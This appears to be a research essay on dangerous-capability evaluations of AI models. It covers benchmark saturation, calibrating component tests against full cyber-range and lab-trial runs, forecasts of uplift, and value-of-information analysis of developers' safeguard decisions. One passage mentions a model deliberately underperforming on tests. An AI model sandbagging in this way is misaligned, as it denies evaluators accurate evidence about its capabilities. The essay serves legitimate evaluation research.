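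How long a test stays useful also depends on its purpose. Righetti is thinking of batteries that reassure people by showing that models do worse than experts. The Virology Capabilities Test could no longer provide that reassurance once o3 beat most of the virologists in early 2025. It has stayed useful for comparing models much longer, since even GPT-6.2 Astra scored only about 61%. OpenAI cheaply extended the useful life of ProtocolQA, part of the 2024 benchmark LAB-Bench, by making a short-answer version, on which GPT-6 Astra still missed the cut-off.

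Trials go out of date as newer models replace the ones they tested. The Active Site tasks are as hard as ever, but the models that the novices used are old, and four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. Righetti proposes running trials about twice a year to check what the benchmarks seem to show. That would cost $3.8 million a year at the original price, although later trials should cost less to set up because the tasks and procedures already exist.

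It is hard to extend a battery's useful life by making its tasks longer. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks the best models could complete with 80% success was doubling every 4.7 months. If that rate holds, doubling the length of a battery's hardest task keeps the battery useful for only another 4.7 months. It also doubles the time human experts must spend on that task to provide a baseline.

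Even this calculation can be too optimistic. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, could complete tasks of about 16 minutes at that success rate. The longest task in AISI's battery takes an expert 12 hours, 45 times as long. Closing that gap would take about five and a half doublings, or 26 months at the February rate. But Claude Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt well within a year of Sonnet 4.5's release.

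### Leaks and saturation

A battery can also become less useful over time because its answers leak. If a model has seen them in training, its score partly reflects memory, a problem called contamination. Ghanem says this has effectively happened to public capture-the-flag puzzles, because people who solve them like to publish their solutions. However, public competitions have the great advantage of a free human baseline from hundreds of players, while an assessor who commissions private puzzles has to pay people to attempt them.

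Private tests can also leak. DSIT told the contractor for its company-network ranges not to try the tasks on any model that kept a log, presumably so the details wouldn't end up in training data.

ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack, shows how quickly a test can stop being useful. On 23 July 2026, the British and American government institutes were still using it to compare the Chinese model Kimi K3 with other models (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Less than six weeks later, OpenAI announced that Astra had scored 100%.

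OpenAI was worried about contamination, so it built a new version from 20 V8 flaws disclosed between June and August. Astra scored 39.0% on the new version, according to *GPT-6 Astra*, a blog post by the Italian technology company noze.

Memorisation may not account for all of Astra's 61-point drop, because the new flaws may be harder to exploit. The sample is also small. If the 20 new flaws are representative of recent V8 flaws in general, the 95% margin on the 39% score is about 21 points either way. To separate memory from difficulty, a tester could run both sets on a model whose training ended before the older flaws were disclosed. If that model also did much worse on the new set, the new set is probably harder.

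Future models will probably read about the new version's 20 flaws in training too, so the test needs new flaws regularly. Replacing the flaws addresses contamination but not necessarily saturation, which requires harder tasks. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* observes that many benchmarks of specific cyber tasks are starting to saturate, and recommends building harder ones and testing models on complete scenarios.

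Complete scenarios don't always stay useful longer than component tasks. The Last Ones could still separate models after Mythos Preview first completed it, whereas Zero Energy was saturated the first time it was used. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, however, so the range can still show whether a model from another company has caught up with Astra. AISI plans to use it that way, according to Thesis9. Time and cost can also separate models that always succeed, although a faster attacker couldn't necessarily beat a harder network.

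### Comparing models over the years

Since 2023, the AI Security Institute has moved from questioning models in a chat to capture-the-flag puzzles and then to cyber ranges. Each change made sense, but scores on different kinds of test can't be compared directly, so they don't show how much models have improved over that period.

The simplest way to keep scores comparable is to keep the test setup the same. AISI could estimate a doubling time from its separate cyber tasks only because it kept the agent software and token limit fixed. Leaving out any one of the models before Mythos Preview still gives an estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

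Agent software can change the ranking of models as well as their scores. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that only Claude Mythos finished a test of breaking into a live network, but that a cheap piece of agent software then closed the gap. Anyone comparing two scores from different years needs to know whether the agent software was the same.

When something has to change, testers should at least record the change. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) leaves its original results unchanged and puts newer models and revised rankings in an addendum, so readers can still see the starting point. AISI should likewise record its new limits on internet access, since its agents had no such limits during the Zero Energy test.

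Recording a change to a test doesn't show how much it affected the scores. To measure the effect, testers can run an older model again under the new conditions. AISI scored Mythos Preview at 73% on the expert puzzles and later at 68.6%. GPT-5.5's score falls between the two, and only the later Mythos Preview score comes from the same comparison as GPT-5.5's.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) calls GPT-5.6 Sol the control model on Zero Energy. Its failures show that the range was not trivially easy. They would be much less useful for checking a revised version of the range, because a model that fails every attempt can't do any worse if the revision makes the network harder. A good control model succeeds some of the time. Testers also need continued access to it, which they could lose if its developer withdraws it.

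Another method is to reuse some of the old tasks in the new battery. If an old model scored 80% on the original battery and a new model scores 50% on a harder replacement, those scores alone don't show which model is better. But if the two batteries share 50 tasks, and the old model solved 25 of them while the new one solves 40, the new model is probably better. The shared tasks have to stay secret for years, because if they leak, newer models will seem to have improved more than they have.

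Versions of a range can also share parts. AISI plans to include a starting point inside the network in the next version of Zero Energy. Models effectively started inside in the first version, so results from the two versions could be compared if AISI leaves enough of the network unchanged.

Testers can put batteries on a common scale even when they share no tasks. *ai task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* combines five sets of tasks, from terminal commands that take less than a minute to puzzles that take hours, and ranks the tasks by how long a person needs. On this scale, the length of task that models can complete doubles about every five months, which is close to AISI's estimate. But human time is an imperfect measure of difficulty for a model, which may struggle with something a person does quickly. AISI also timed experts on only a little over a third of its tasks and relied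 on estimates for the rest.

To be comparable over time, each human trial needs its own control group. A later trial can't safely reuse the results of the 76 people who had only the internet in 2025, because new recruits may be more able and what they can find online will have changed. It should also keep the same tasks, entry requirements and time limits, so that researchers can compare how much access to a model helped in each trial, even if novices in general have become better or worse at the work. Tests with live defenders will have a similar problem, because their results depend on the defenders' skill.

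### A comparable score or the best one?

A test that keeps its 2025 settings will increasingly underestimate what models can do, because attackers will use better agent software and larger budgets as these become available. But AISI finds that when it removes its limit of 2.5 million tokens, the best models succeed so often that it can't calculate how long a task they can handle.

The fixed settings may also make progress look slower than it is, because newer models gain more from extra tokens. Raising the limit to 50 million tokens let the best models handle tasks about seven times as long. Suppose the same increase would only have doubled the task length for an older model. If the new model handles tasks four times as long as the old one under the fixed limit, it would handle tasks about 14 times as long under the higher limit (4 × 7 ÷ 2).

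It therefore makes sense to keep two sets of results, one with fixed settings to follow the trend and one with the best available elicitation to decide whether a model is dangerous. One long run can partly serve both purposes. On The Last Ones, AISI records how many steps each model has completed as it uses more tokens, so the same run gives a score at 10 million tokens and another at 100 million. This works as long as a larger token budget doesn't change how the model uses its first 10 million tokens.

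Testing a model with better agent software requires a second set of runs. At Zero Energy's prices, these would cost a few thousand dollars for each model, plus the work of improving the software. In a laboratory trial, comparing ordinary users with well-trained ones would require another group of about 77 people.

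## Can occasional full runs calibrate the cheaper tests?

A laboratory trial costs much more to repeat than a battery, so an assessor might do full runs only occasionally and use them to interpret the battery's scores. The Frontier Model Forum suggests this as one way to set cut-offs, since realistic simulations can show which component scores go with a dangerous capability. Without such data, developers rely instead on comparisons with human experts or on expert judgement plus a safety margin.

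The assessor first gives several models both kinds of test and fits a relation between their battery scores and their success rates in full runs. The assessor can then use a new model's battery score to predict how it would do in a full run. Every so often, the assessor checks a prediction by giving the new model a full run, called a validation run. The assessor should write the prediction down beforehand, because a miss is easy to explain away afterwards.

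### Five invented models

Suppose an assessor has these results:

| Model | Battery score | Full runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 0 of 10 |
| B | 50% | 2 of 10 |
| C | 60% | 2 of 10 |
| D | 70% | 3 of 10 |
| E | 80% | 7 of 10 |

The best-fitting straight line multiplies the battery score by 1.5 and subtracts 62 points. The correlation is high, at 0.92. A sixth model, F, scores 90% on the battery, so the line predicts a 73% success rate in full runs. But the 95% prediction interval extends 55 points either way, so F might complete anywhere from 18% to 100% of its runs.

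The interval is so wide partly because the results of ten runs vary by about 12 points by chance alone. The line is also fitted to only five models, so the margin is 3.18 standard errors instead of the usual 1.96. F lies outside the range of the earlier models, where an error in the slope has more effect. Even for a model that scores 65%, well inside that range, the margin is 42 points.

A cut-off based on this line would be just as uncertain. If the developer is worried about models that complete 30% of full runs, the line gives a cut-off of about 61% on the battery. A model at that cut-off could complete up to 72% of full runs.

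Now suppose F gets a validation run and completes four of ten attempts. This is a weak test of the prediction, because any result other than zero or one success would have fallen within the interval. Refitting the line with F included is more informative. The slope drops from 1.5 to about 1.0, and the forecast for a model that scores 95% falls by about 20 points.

More runs would help. If luck explains all the scatter, 40 runs per model instead of ten would halve the interval. An S-shaped curve would also avoid impossible predictions, such as the straight line's minus 2% for model A, though it would still be fitted to only five models.

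Neither remedy works once the battery saturates. The original line predicts 88% for every model with a perfect battery score, whether the model would complete three full runs in ten or all of them. The problem starts before scores reach 100%. The two OpenAI models that Irregular tested were six points apart on separate network attacks but 32 points apart on complete scenarios. More full runs can't fix this, so the assessor has to make the battery's tasks harder and refit the relation between battery scores and full-run results.

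### A lesson from medicine

Medical researchers often measure a surrogate endpoint, a marker that stands in for the outcome patients care about, because the outcome takes years to observe. In a well-known case, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial of the late 1980s, the surrogate was misleading. Heart-attack survivors with more irregular heartbeats were more likely to die, so doctors gave some of them drugs to suppress the irregular beats. The drugs did so, but more than twice as many patients died on two of the drugs as on a placebo.

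The marker predicted who would die but not what the treatment would do. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict test for surrogate markers, which must capture the treatment's whole effect on the outcome. Later researchers compared many trials to see whether treatments that moved the marker more also changed the outcome more.

The same problem arises in uplift studies. People who answer troubleshooting questions well are probably better in the laboratory too, because both abilities come from experience. Giving novices an AI model improves their answers but doesn't give them that experience. Results from 2025's models fit this pattern. Accuracy on tasks done at a computer rose fourfold, but the amount of laboratory work completed did not increase significantly.

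When a model works alone, the "treatment" is whatever its developer changed. Training on thousands of short puzzles might raise the battery score by ten points without improving planning, and full-run success would then not rise by the 15 points the line predicts. Better memory over long runs could raise full-run success without changing the battery score. So it makes sense to compare gains as well as levels. In the invented example, the battery score rises by ten points from each model to the next, while full-run success rises by 20, 0, 10 and 40 points. Much of that variation could be luck, but the gains give much less reason than the 0.92 correlation between levels to trust the battery as a predictor of full-run success.

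### Correcting many predictions with a few full runs

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a way to combine many cheap predictions with a few expensive measurements. To estimate an average, they take the average prediction and subtract the average error found in the cases where they also know the truth:

estimate = (1/N) Σ f(X̃ᵢ) − (1/n) Σ (f(Xᵢ) − Yᵢ)

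Here f is the prediction, the N cases X̃ have only predictions, and the n cases X also have real results, Y.

Suppose a tester wants to know how often a model can take over networks of a certain type. The tester uses component tests to predict the model's chances on 500 simulated networks, and the predictions average 60%. On another 40 networks, the tester makes the same kind of prediction and also does full runs. These predictions average 58%, but the model succeeds on 18 of the 40, or 45%. The predictions for the 40 networks were 13 points too high on average, so the tester subtracts 13 points from the 60% and gets a corrected estimate of 47%.

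The 95% margin is 1.96 × √(variance of the errors/n + variance of the predictions/N). If the standard deviation is 30 points for the errors and 35 for the predictions, the margin is about 10 points. The 40 full runs alone would give a margin of about 15 points, and matching the combined estimate with full runs alone would take roughly 100.

In its basic form, the method assumes that both sets of cases are random draws from the same population and that nobody used these data to build the prediction rule. The simple margin also needs a reasonably large sample. Biased predictions don't bias the estimate, because the second term removes the bias. But poor predictions can make the estimate less precise than one from the full runs alone. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version that multiplies every prediction by an adjustable weight. A weight of zero removes the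 predictions from the estimate, and a well-chosen weight makes the estimate at least as precise as one from the full runs alone.

This method can reduce the number of full runs a model needs, but it doesn't justify skipping them for the next model. Developers build a new frontier model to be better than earlier ones, so it isn't a random draw from them. Angelopoulos and colleagues extend the method to some kinds of shift between the two populations, but an assessor would still have to know what kind of shift had occurred.

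Calibrating component tests with full runs also requires far more simulated networks than testers seem to have. Irregular's comparison, for example, used only ten scenarios. The approach is more practical for grading written attack plans. An automatic grader could score every plan, and specialists could regrade a random sample to correct the automatic scores.

### Estimating success from partial progress

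Full runs are least informative when success is rare. If a task has two stages and the model passes each one 5% of the time, it will complete the task once in 400 attempts on average, and 100 full runs will produce no successes about 78% of the time. Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed splitting such tasks into milestones. The tester starts the model at each stage as if it had already completed the earlier ones, then multiplies the success rates. A hundred attempts at each stage would produce about five successes per stage, enough for a rough estimate.

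In *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) checked this method against full runs. They made 100 full runs of each of ten multi-step tasks, mostly from a public benchmark for AI assistants, and 100 attempts at each milestone. The method worked well when a run counted as a success only if the model passed every milestone in order, and the true rate fell outside the 97.5% confidence interval for just one task. When only the final answer mattered, the true rate fell outside the interval for seven tasks, and the estimates were consistently too low.

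The estimates were too low because the models sometimes reached the answer by another route. Højmark and colleagues had deliberately picked tasks in which each step depends on the previous one, which should have favoured the method. A network intrusion usually offers more routes, so the error could well be larger there. The study used GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the size of the error may not carry over to current models.

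DeepMind's fallback method did worse. When the model is stuck, an expert goes through its possible next actions, starting with the one the model considers most likely, and picks the first that would make progress. If that action is in position i, the method multiplies the estimated chance of success by 1/(i(i + 1)), so even picking the first option halves the estimate. A model that needed no help over ten steps would have an estimated success rate of about 0.1% (0.5¹⁰). The estimates were too low on every task and correlated only weakly with the true rates.

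Milestone estimates can also be too high. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) describes mathematics problems on which a model solves every intermediate step when asked separately but still fails the whole problem. How often this happens seems to depend on the problems and the model. In three of the paper's problem collections, the small model Qwen3-8B passed every step for only 3 of 94 problem families, so on those it mostly lacked the separate skills too. Because the estimates can be wrong in either direction, an assessor can't correct them by a standard amount and needs some full runs of the same kind of task.

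The chance of completing an attack also depends on what happens after a failed attempt. Suppose an attack has four milestones, each attempt at a milestone has a 10% chance of success, and the model can make 20 attempts in total. It has about a 13% chance of finishing if it keeps its progress after each failure, but less than 0.2% if every failure sends it back to the start.

In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) calculate what evaluators can conclude when every attempt fails, depending on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failure. Their example has four milestones with ten failed attempts at each. If failures send the agent back to the start, evaluators can conclude with 97.5% confidence that it has at most a 1% chance of completing the task in up to 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress, they can conclude this for only ten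 attempts.

Both figures assume that the agent can't skip a milestone or find another route. They also assume that its chance of success from any position it reaches in real use is no higher than from the tester's prepared starting point. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues point out that the milestone tests don't check this. Full runs can provide some evidence, because the tester can compare how well the agent does from positions it reached itself with how well it does from prepared ones.

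### What forecasters expected from the Active Site trial

Before anyone knew the result of the Active Site trial, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict it. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report the forecasts of 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. Each forecaster estimated how many novices would complete all three core tasks. The medians were:

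| | Internet only | Models and internet |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| **Actual result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

The overall median for the group with models was about five times too high. The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. The differences are noisy because each group had so few people, but the order of the three groups stayed the same in more than 75% of resampled datasets.

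The virologists made the least accurate forecasts, mainly because they overestimated how well novices do without AI. They expected models to raise the success rate by only about a third, while the superforecasters expected models to double it. The trial was too small to rule out either ratio, so it is better evidence against the forecasters' success rates than against their predicted increases.

These forecasters calibrated by judgment, using benchmark scores and general experience, because they had no earlier trial of this size for comparison. After they saw the result, their median forecast for the model group was 7% in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 repeat. Half of the 2026 forecasts fell between 6% and 7.5%. The forecasts agreed this closely even though they rested largely on one trial, in which four people with models finished. The true completion rate for that group could have been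 anywhere from about 1% to 13%.

The survey also covered the link between a trial and actual harm, which no experiment can test. The forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. If a repeat of the trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with models and 5% without, the median estimate would roughly double, from 0.3% to 0.7%. After learning the real result, 26 of the 65 forecasters who answered again lowered their estimate, 30 did not change it and nine raised it.

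### A trial every six months

In the post for METR, Righetti proposes twice-yearly trials to validate the benchmarks that developers run on every model in between. Developers typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and deploying it, which is too short for an eight-week trial, even without the recruitment and ethics approval that come first. Righetti suggests that if policymakers ever need constant evidence, a continuous trial could keep recruiting participants as new models come out.

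The proposal depends on release decisions being reversible. Suppose a developer releases a model in March after reassuring benchmark results, and a trial in July finds that it helps novices far more than expected. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can tighten its safeguards in July. Righetti thinks a few months of elevated risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. The developer also needs stronger safeguards ready, since they can take months to build.

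None of this works for a model whose weights anyone can download, because the developer can't recall the copies. Righetti also excludes cases where the stakes are intolerably high or the next trial is too far away. The high-stakes exception could cover many cases, since the proposal is meant for catastrophic risks. A developer that relies on reversibility should be able to say how much harm someone could do before the next result arrives.

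At two trials a year, the fifth data point would come two years after the first, and the invented example shows that five points can support only weak conclusions. Each point would also be less certain than it looks if few participants finish. Counting success on individual tasks or steps would give more precise results, but it would move the test back toward a component battery. Cybersecurity testers could collect a dozen points within weeks by including older models. Forecasts of ordinary benchmark scores already draw on larger samples. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* tested six forecasting methods on past results from 38 models. Several of the methods first predict a general measure of capability and then use it to predict the benchmark score. Calibration could usefully follow the same approach, though a benchmark score is much easier to predict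 than success in a laboratory.

New generations of models can also change the relation between benchmark scores and uplift. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models handle poor prompts better, which could make a model far more useful to a novice without raising its score on well-written benchmark questions. A relation fitted to 2025 models would then underestimate uplift. For the same reason, the forecasters' 7% for a 2026 repeat seems rather low.

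Hong and colleagues also expect novices to become better at getting help from models as they gain experience with them and as interfaces improve. Specialised biology software and tools that automate laboratory work could add to the effect. All of these changes would make an old calibration underestimate what people can do with a model that has a given score.

To tell the changes apart, each new trial could include a group with an older model, a group with current models and a group with no model. If the older model helps more than it did in its first trial, people have probably learned to use it better. Any further gain in the group with current models is then more likely to come from the models themselves. With groups as small as Active Site's, though, only a large change would be detectable.

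## When is a full run worth its cost?

A full run is worth its cost if its result could change a decision and the better decision is worth more than the run costs. If a developer will add safeguards whatever the result, even a perfect simulation won't improve that decision, though the result may still be useful to someone else.

### The value of information

Decision theorists measure this by subtraction. They start with the expected loss of the best choice someone can make now, which is each possible loss multiplied by its probability and added up. They then work out the expected loss if the person can see the test result before choosing. The difference is the value of information:

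value = min E[loss] − E[min E[loss | result]]

Each "min" picks the choice with the lowest expected loss, and in the second term that choice can depend on the result. The value is never negative, because a person can always ignore a useless result. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) uses this definition and adds that the value of a new signal alone is usually the wrong measure for someone who already has information. An assessor who has already run a component battery should likewise ask what a full run would add to it.

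The definition assumes that people make the best use of what they learn, but they may not. Gekker and colleagues want evaluators to establish which decisions depend on the test, and whether it will be the only evidence, before they build anything. If a panel of experts would overrule a reassuring result every time, the chance of getting one doesn't justify the cost of the test.

### An invented decision

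Suppose a developer can add safeguards that cost 10 and prevent the harm completely. Without them, releasing a capable model costs 100 on average, and releasing an incapable one costs nothing. Safeguards are then the better choice whenever the model has more than a 10% chance of being capable.

The developer can choose between a battery that detects 95% of capable models but clears only 60% of the others, and a full run that detects 70% and clears 98%. The full run misses more because a long run can fail for reasons that wouldn't stop an attacker. It raises fewer false alarms because a model that completes the pathway has shown that it can join the steps.

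| Chance of capability before testing | Test | Chance if the model fails | Chance if the model passes | Expected loss | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | None | | | 10 | |
| 30% | Battery | 3.4% | 50% | 7.15 | 2.85 |
| 30% | Full run | 11.6% | 94% | 10 | 0 |
| 8% | None | | | 8 | |
| 8% | Battery | 0.7% | 17% | 4.84 | 3.16 |
| 8% | Full run | 2.6% | 75% | 3.14 | 4.86 |

If a model has a 30% chance of being capable, the developer would add safeguards without any test. The battery is useful because a model that fails it has only a 3.4% chance of being capable, so the developer can release it without safeguards and save the 10. A model that fails the full run still has an 11.6% chance, which is above the cut-off, so the developer would add safeguards whatever the result and the full run is worth nothing.

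At 8%, the developer would release without safeguards, so a test is useful only if it leads to a warning. Both tests can do that, but the battery also flags 40% of harmless models, which then get safeguards they don't need.

A developer who leans towards safeguards needs a test that rarely misses a capable model, while one who leans towards release also has to worry about false alarms. With these numbers, the full run is the better test when the starting chance is below about 14%, and the battery is better above that. The battery can change the decision only when the starting chance is between about 4.5% and 57%, and the full run only when it is between about 0.3% and 27%.

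These gains don't yet account for the price of the test. If each unit were worth $1 million, a full run at the Active Site trial's price of $1.9 million would leave a gain of about 3.0 at the 8% starting chance, after subtracting its price. A battery that cost as much as the Virology Capabilities Test ($0.4 million) would leave about 2.8. The difference is small enough that the battery would be the better choice because it can be reused. A dozen more runs on an existing cyber range cost so little that price would hardly matter.

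### Which model should get the full run?

The battery result changes the assessor's starting chance for the full run. If the chance was 8% before the battery, it rises to 17% for a model that passes, and a full run is then worth 3.5. For a model that fails, a full run is worth only about 0.25.

For a developer who starts at 30%, the full run is useful only when the model fails the battery. Passing the battery raises the 30% to 50%, and failing the full run would then lower it only to 24%, so the run is worthless after a pass. If the model fails the battery, the full run is worth about 2.0 as a second check. The Frontier Model Forum suggests following up with a threat simulation when a model gets past the bottlenecks, which suits the developer who began at 8% but not the one who began at 30%.

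These figures hold only if the two tests' errors are independent. If the model is deliberately underperforming, or the agent software is bad, the model may fail both tests for the same reason, and the second test adds less information.

Better elicitation can also change whether a full run is worthwhile. Suppose a larger budget and better tools raise its detection rate from 70% to 90%. At a starting chance of 30%, the run's value rises from zero to 4.2, which is more than the battery's. Eliminating all its false alarms instead would leave its value at zero. A developer who already leans towards safeguards should therefore probably spend money on better elicitation before spending it on reducing false alarms.

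### Anthropic's precaution in May 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a set of protections called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) without having established that the model needed them. They would be needed if the model could significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain, produce or deploy weapons of mass destruction. The protections include tighter security against theft of the model and classifiers that block a narrow range of dangerous exchanges.

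Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) shows that the company had largely decided to apply ASL-3 protections before it had the test results. After releasing Claude Sonnet 3.7, which was below the threshold but improving, it resolved to protect its next most advanced model even if nobody had yet shown this was necessary. It wanted the protections ready early and expected to have to refine them in use. Opus 4 then did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some weapons-related proxy tasks, and some outside testers found it different in kind from anything they had tested before. Anthropic concluded that it couldn't rule out the need for ASL-3.

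The tests did matter for another model, Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released at the same time under the ordinary ASL-2 protections. It had improved too, but more modestly, and its results didn't approach the thresholds of concern. The comparatively cheap tests had cleared a model, which is also what makes the invented battery useful at 30%.

A laboratory trial probably would not have cleared Opus 4. The Active Site trial, which included Opus 4, found no significant benefit, but it had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of a novice's odds of success. If the starting chance that the model had such an effect was 30%, the null result would lower it to about 22%. For a tripling, which the trial had a 73% chance of detecting, the same starting chance would fall to about 11%. Both figures are above the 10% cut-off in the invented example, and the real cut-off was presumably much lower, because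 Anthropic expected its classifiers to add a moderate amount of computing and block some legitimate requests, which are small burdens compared with a biological attack.

Anthropic also kept the option of returning to ordinary protections if further testing showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold. It warned that determining whether a model has reached a threshold takes longer as models get closer to it. Applying stronger protections as a precaution lets a developer release a model while testing continues, and a late result can still save money by showing that those protections are unnecessary. But a small trial with a null result usually isn't strong enough evidence to clear the model.

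OpenAI is in a similar position with GPT-6 Astra, which it treats as High in biology as a precaution. OpenAI suspects that two of the three tests Astra passed are saturated, and it may retire them. As a battery saturates, it clears a smaller share of harmless models. In the invented example at 8%, if that share falls from 60% to 25%, the developer does better to ignore the battery. A laboratory study could then be the only test left that might change the decision, even if it was too expensive to be the first choice.

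### OpenAI's decisions on Astra

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity if it can either exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems or attack hardened targets from end to end. A developer can therefore show that a model is Critical by testing for whichever ability is easier to test. Ruling out Critical requires showing that the model lacks both abilities, and separate exploit challenges can't establish whether it can carry out an end-to-end attack. A full run could change the classification mainly for a model that falls short on exploits.

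OpenAI needed only expert assessments and a few days of evaluations to decide in August that it couldn't rule out Critical capability in Astra. It began isolating its test environments, restricting network access, strengthening protection of the model's weights, and monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent. A Critical model needs safeguards during development, so waiting months for a new cyber range would have meant either stopping work on Astra or continuing without adequate protection.

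From then on, safeguards were the default, and only strong evidence that Astra was below the threshold could have changed that. Evidence from the following weeks suggested instead that Astra had reached the threshold, and OpenAI designated the model Critical on 1 September.

That evidence may have been worth gathering even though it confirmed the precaution, because weak results might have let OpenAI release Astra earlier or with fewer restrictions. OpenAI acknowledges that the safeguards can slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work, and reports in its safety overview that monitoring every use of Astra with tools takes significant computing power. Knowing that the danger lay in exploit development presumably also helped OpenAI decide which uses to restrict to a small group of testers.

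It is hard to say how much of this the capability tests caused. After the two-week pause that followed the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI kept some larger training runs for future versions of Astra on hold while it set stricter requirements for their training environments. It restarted the large frontier run on 28 August. OpenAI might have taken many of the same measures after the break-in even if Astra had done badly on every test.

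### What was Zero Energy still good for?

AISI published its Zero Energy results almost three months after GPT-6 Astra's release, too late to affect it.

By contrast, AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra a few days before the model came out. But the result was unlikely to change the classification, because OpenAI already rated the previous version Critical, and failure on a single network wouldn't have shown that the new model had lost the ability to attack hardened software.

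A full run could have mattered more for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High. If Sol had taken over Zero Energy before its release in July, OpenAI would have had a reason to reconsider that rating. Sol later failed every attempt, but nobody could have known that in advance. Models just below a threshold are often better candidates for an expensive run than more capable models that have already crossed it.

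Zero Energy was more useful for deciding how much other organisations should spend on defence, which isn't OpenAI's decision. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded on the day AISI published its results. In NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), Peter Haigh writes that progress in frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". Constantin reports that NCSC told organisations to reassess their resilience now.

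Most companies will keep their present defences unless something alarms them, so they are like the developer at 8%. A full run suits that kind of decision because a successful attack is hard to dismiss. Directors may also find an attack on a well-designed office network easier to apply to their own business than a score on browser exploits.

### Evidence that comes too late

A correct test result is worth less if it arrives late. Suppose that in the invented example both the harm and the cost of safeguards build up evenly over a year. At a starting chance of 8%, the developer releases the model while waiting for the full run, which would be worth 4.86 if the result were immediate. If the result takes four months, a third of the year has passed and the run is worth about 3.2, no more than a battery that gives its result immediately. If it takes six months, the run is worth 2.4.

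A developer at 30% who uses a sensitive enough run has safeguards on while waiting for the result. The delay causes some unnecessary refusals for users and costs the developer some money, but it doesn't expose anyone to a dangerous model without safeguards. This is a good reason to start with precautions when the result will take a long time.

A result can also become outdated before the trial ends, as happened when four newer models came out during the Active Site trial. If novices had done far better with the mid-2025 models, developers would have had good reason to expect at least as much from the next ones, since new models rarely lose skills. A null result becomes outdated sooner because the next model may help novices even if the tested ones didn't. The Active Site trial would probably have been more useful for later release decisions if it had found a large effect.

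Sometimes a firm gets evidence on time but cannot act on it. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) examines a firm that received evaluation findings about its deployed AI every fortnight but changed the production system only three times during the study. After a change in April, critical failures rose for six weeks before they fell. The study suggests that the firm was limited more by its capacity to make repairs than by a lack of information, although a policy of bundling changes would have produced the same pattern.

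In the post for METR, Righetti argues that developers should test safeguards before a trial shows a need for them, and decide beforehand which results would lead them to deploy the safeguards. Using safeguards early gives engineers time to reduce mistaken refusals, which was also one of Anthropic's reasons for acting early. If a developer needs six months to build its classifiers, getting a trial result two months sooner does little good unless it has already started building them.

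### Releases that can't be taken back

A developer can't recall published weights, so anything it wants to learn from a full run, it has to learn first.

The possible loss is larger too, because the developer can't cut the harm short. Suppose the loss from publishing a capable model's weights is 1,000 instead of 100, while the loss from keeping the model on the developer's own servers with safeguards is still 10. The cut-off falls from 10% to 1%. A developer who starts with an 8% chance that the model is capable now leans towards keeping the weights private. If the model fails the full run, that chance falls only to 2.6%, which is still above the cut-off, so the run has no value. It would have to detect almost 89% of capable models to justify publication. The battery can still lower the chance to 0.7%, which is below the cut-off, so it's worth about 1.6.

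The most serious decisions call for better evidence, but the most realistic test doesn't always provide it. A test used to justify an irreversible release must above all be unlikely to miss a dangerous capability. A realistic run with too few attempts or a small computing budget doesn't meet that requirement. Several overlapping tests might, provided they don't all miss the same thing.

Waiting for a full run also delays the model's release. If the drawbacks of that delay outweigh the value of the run, the developer should decide on the evidence it has, which may well mean keeping the weights private.

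### Building tests before anyone needs them

These calculations assume the test already exists, but AISI took five months to build Zero Energy. Someone has to decide to build a hard test before knowing which model it will be needed for.

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, model how late the warning may come. They place dangers on a single scale of severity, y, and give the tests a sensitivity r(y) at each level. A model's true level is yₜ, and the evaluators' estimate is the highest level at which any test detects danger. If the model has passed a threshold y\*, the chance that the tests haven't detected the crossing is:

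P(missed) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y\* to yₜ

Only tests whose difficulty lies between the threshold and the model's true level can show that the model has crossed the threshold. Passing an easier test doesn't show this, and the model fails harder ones.

In one illustration, the scale runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is 5, and models advance one level per step. With sensitive tests at every level, evaluators detect the crossing half a step late on average. With a quarter of that sensitivity, they are 1.5 steps late, and there is just under a 10% chance that they never detect it.

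Bova and colleagues then suppose that testing almost stops above level 6. The less sensitive tests then miss the crossing 40% of the time. If the threshold is above the point where testing thins out, the chance of missing the crossing is over 80%. But if evaluators put all their effort into the hardest tests, they lose track of models approaching the threshold and may detect the crossing about a step late. In the model, the better approach is to build some harder tests while continuing to test close to the current frontier.

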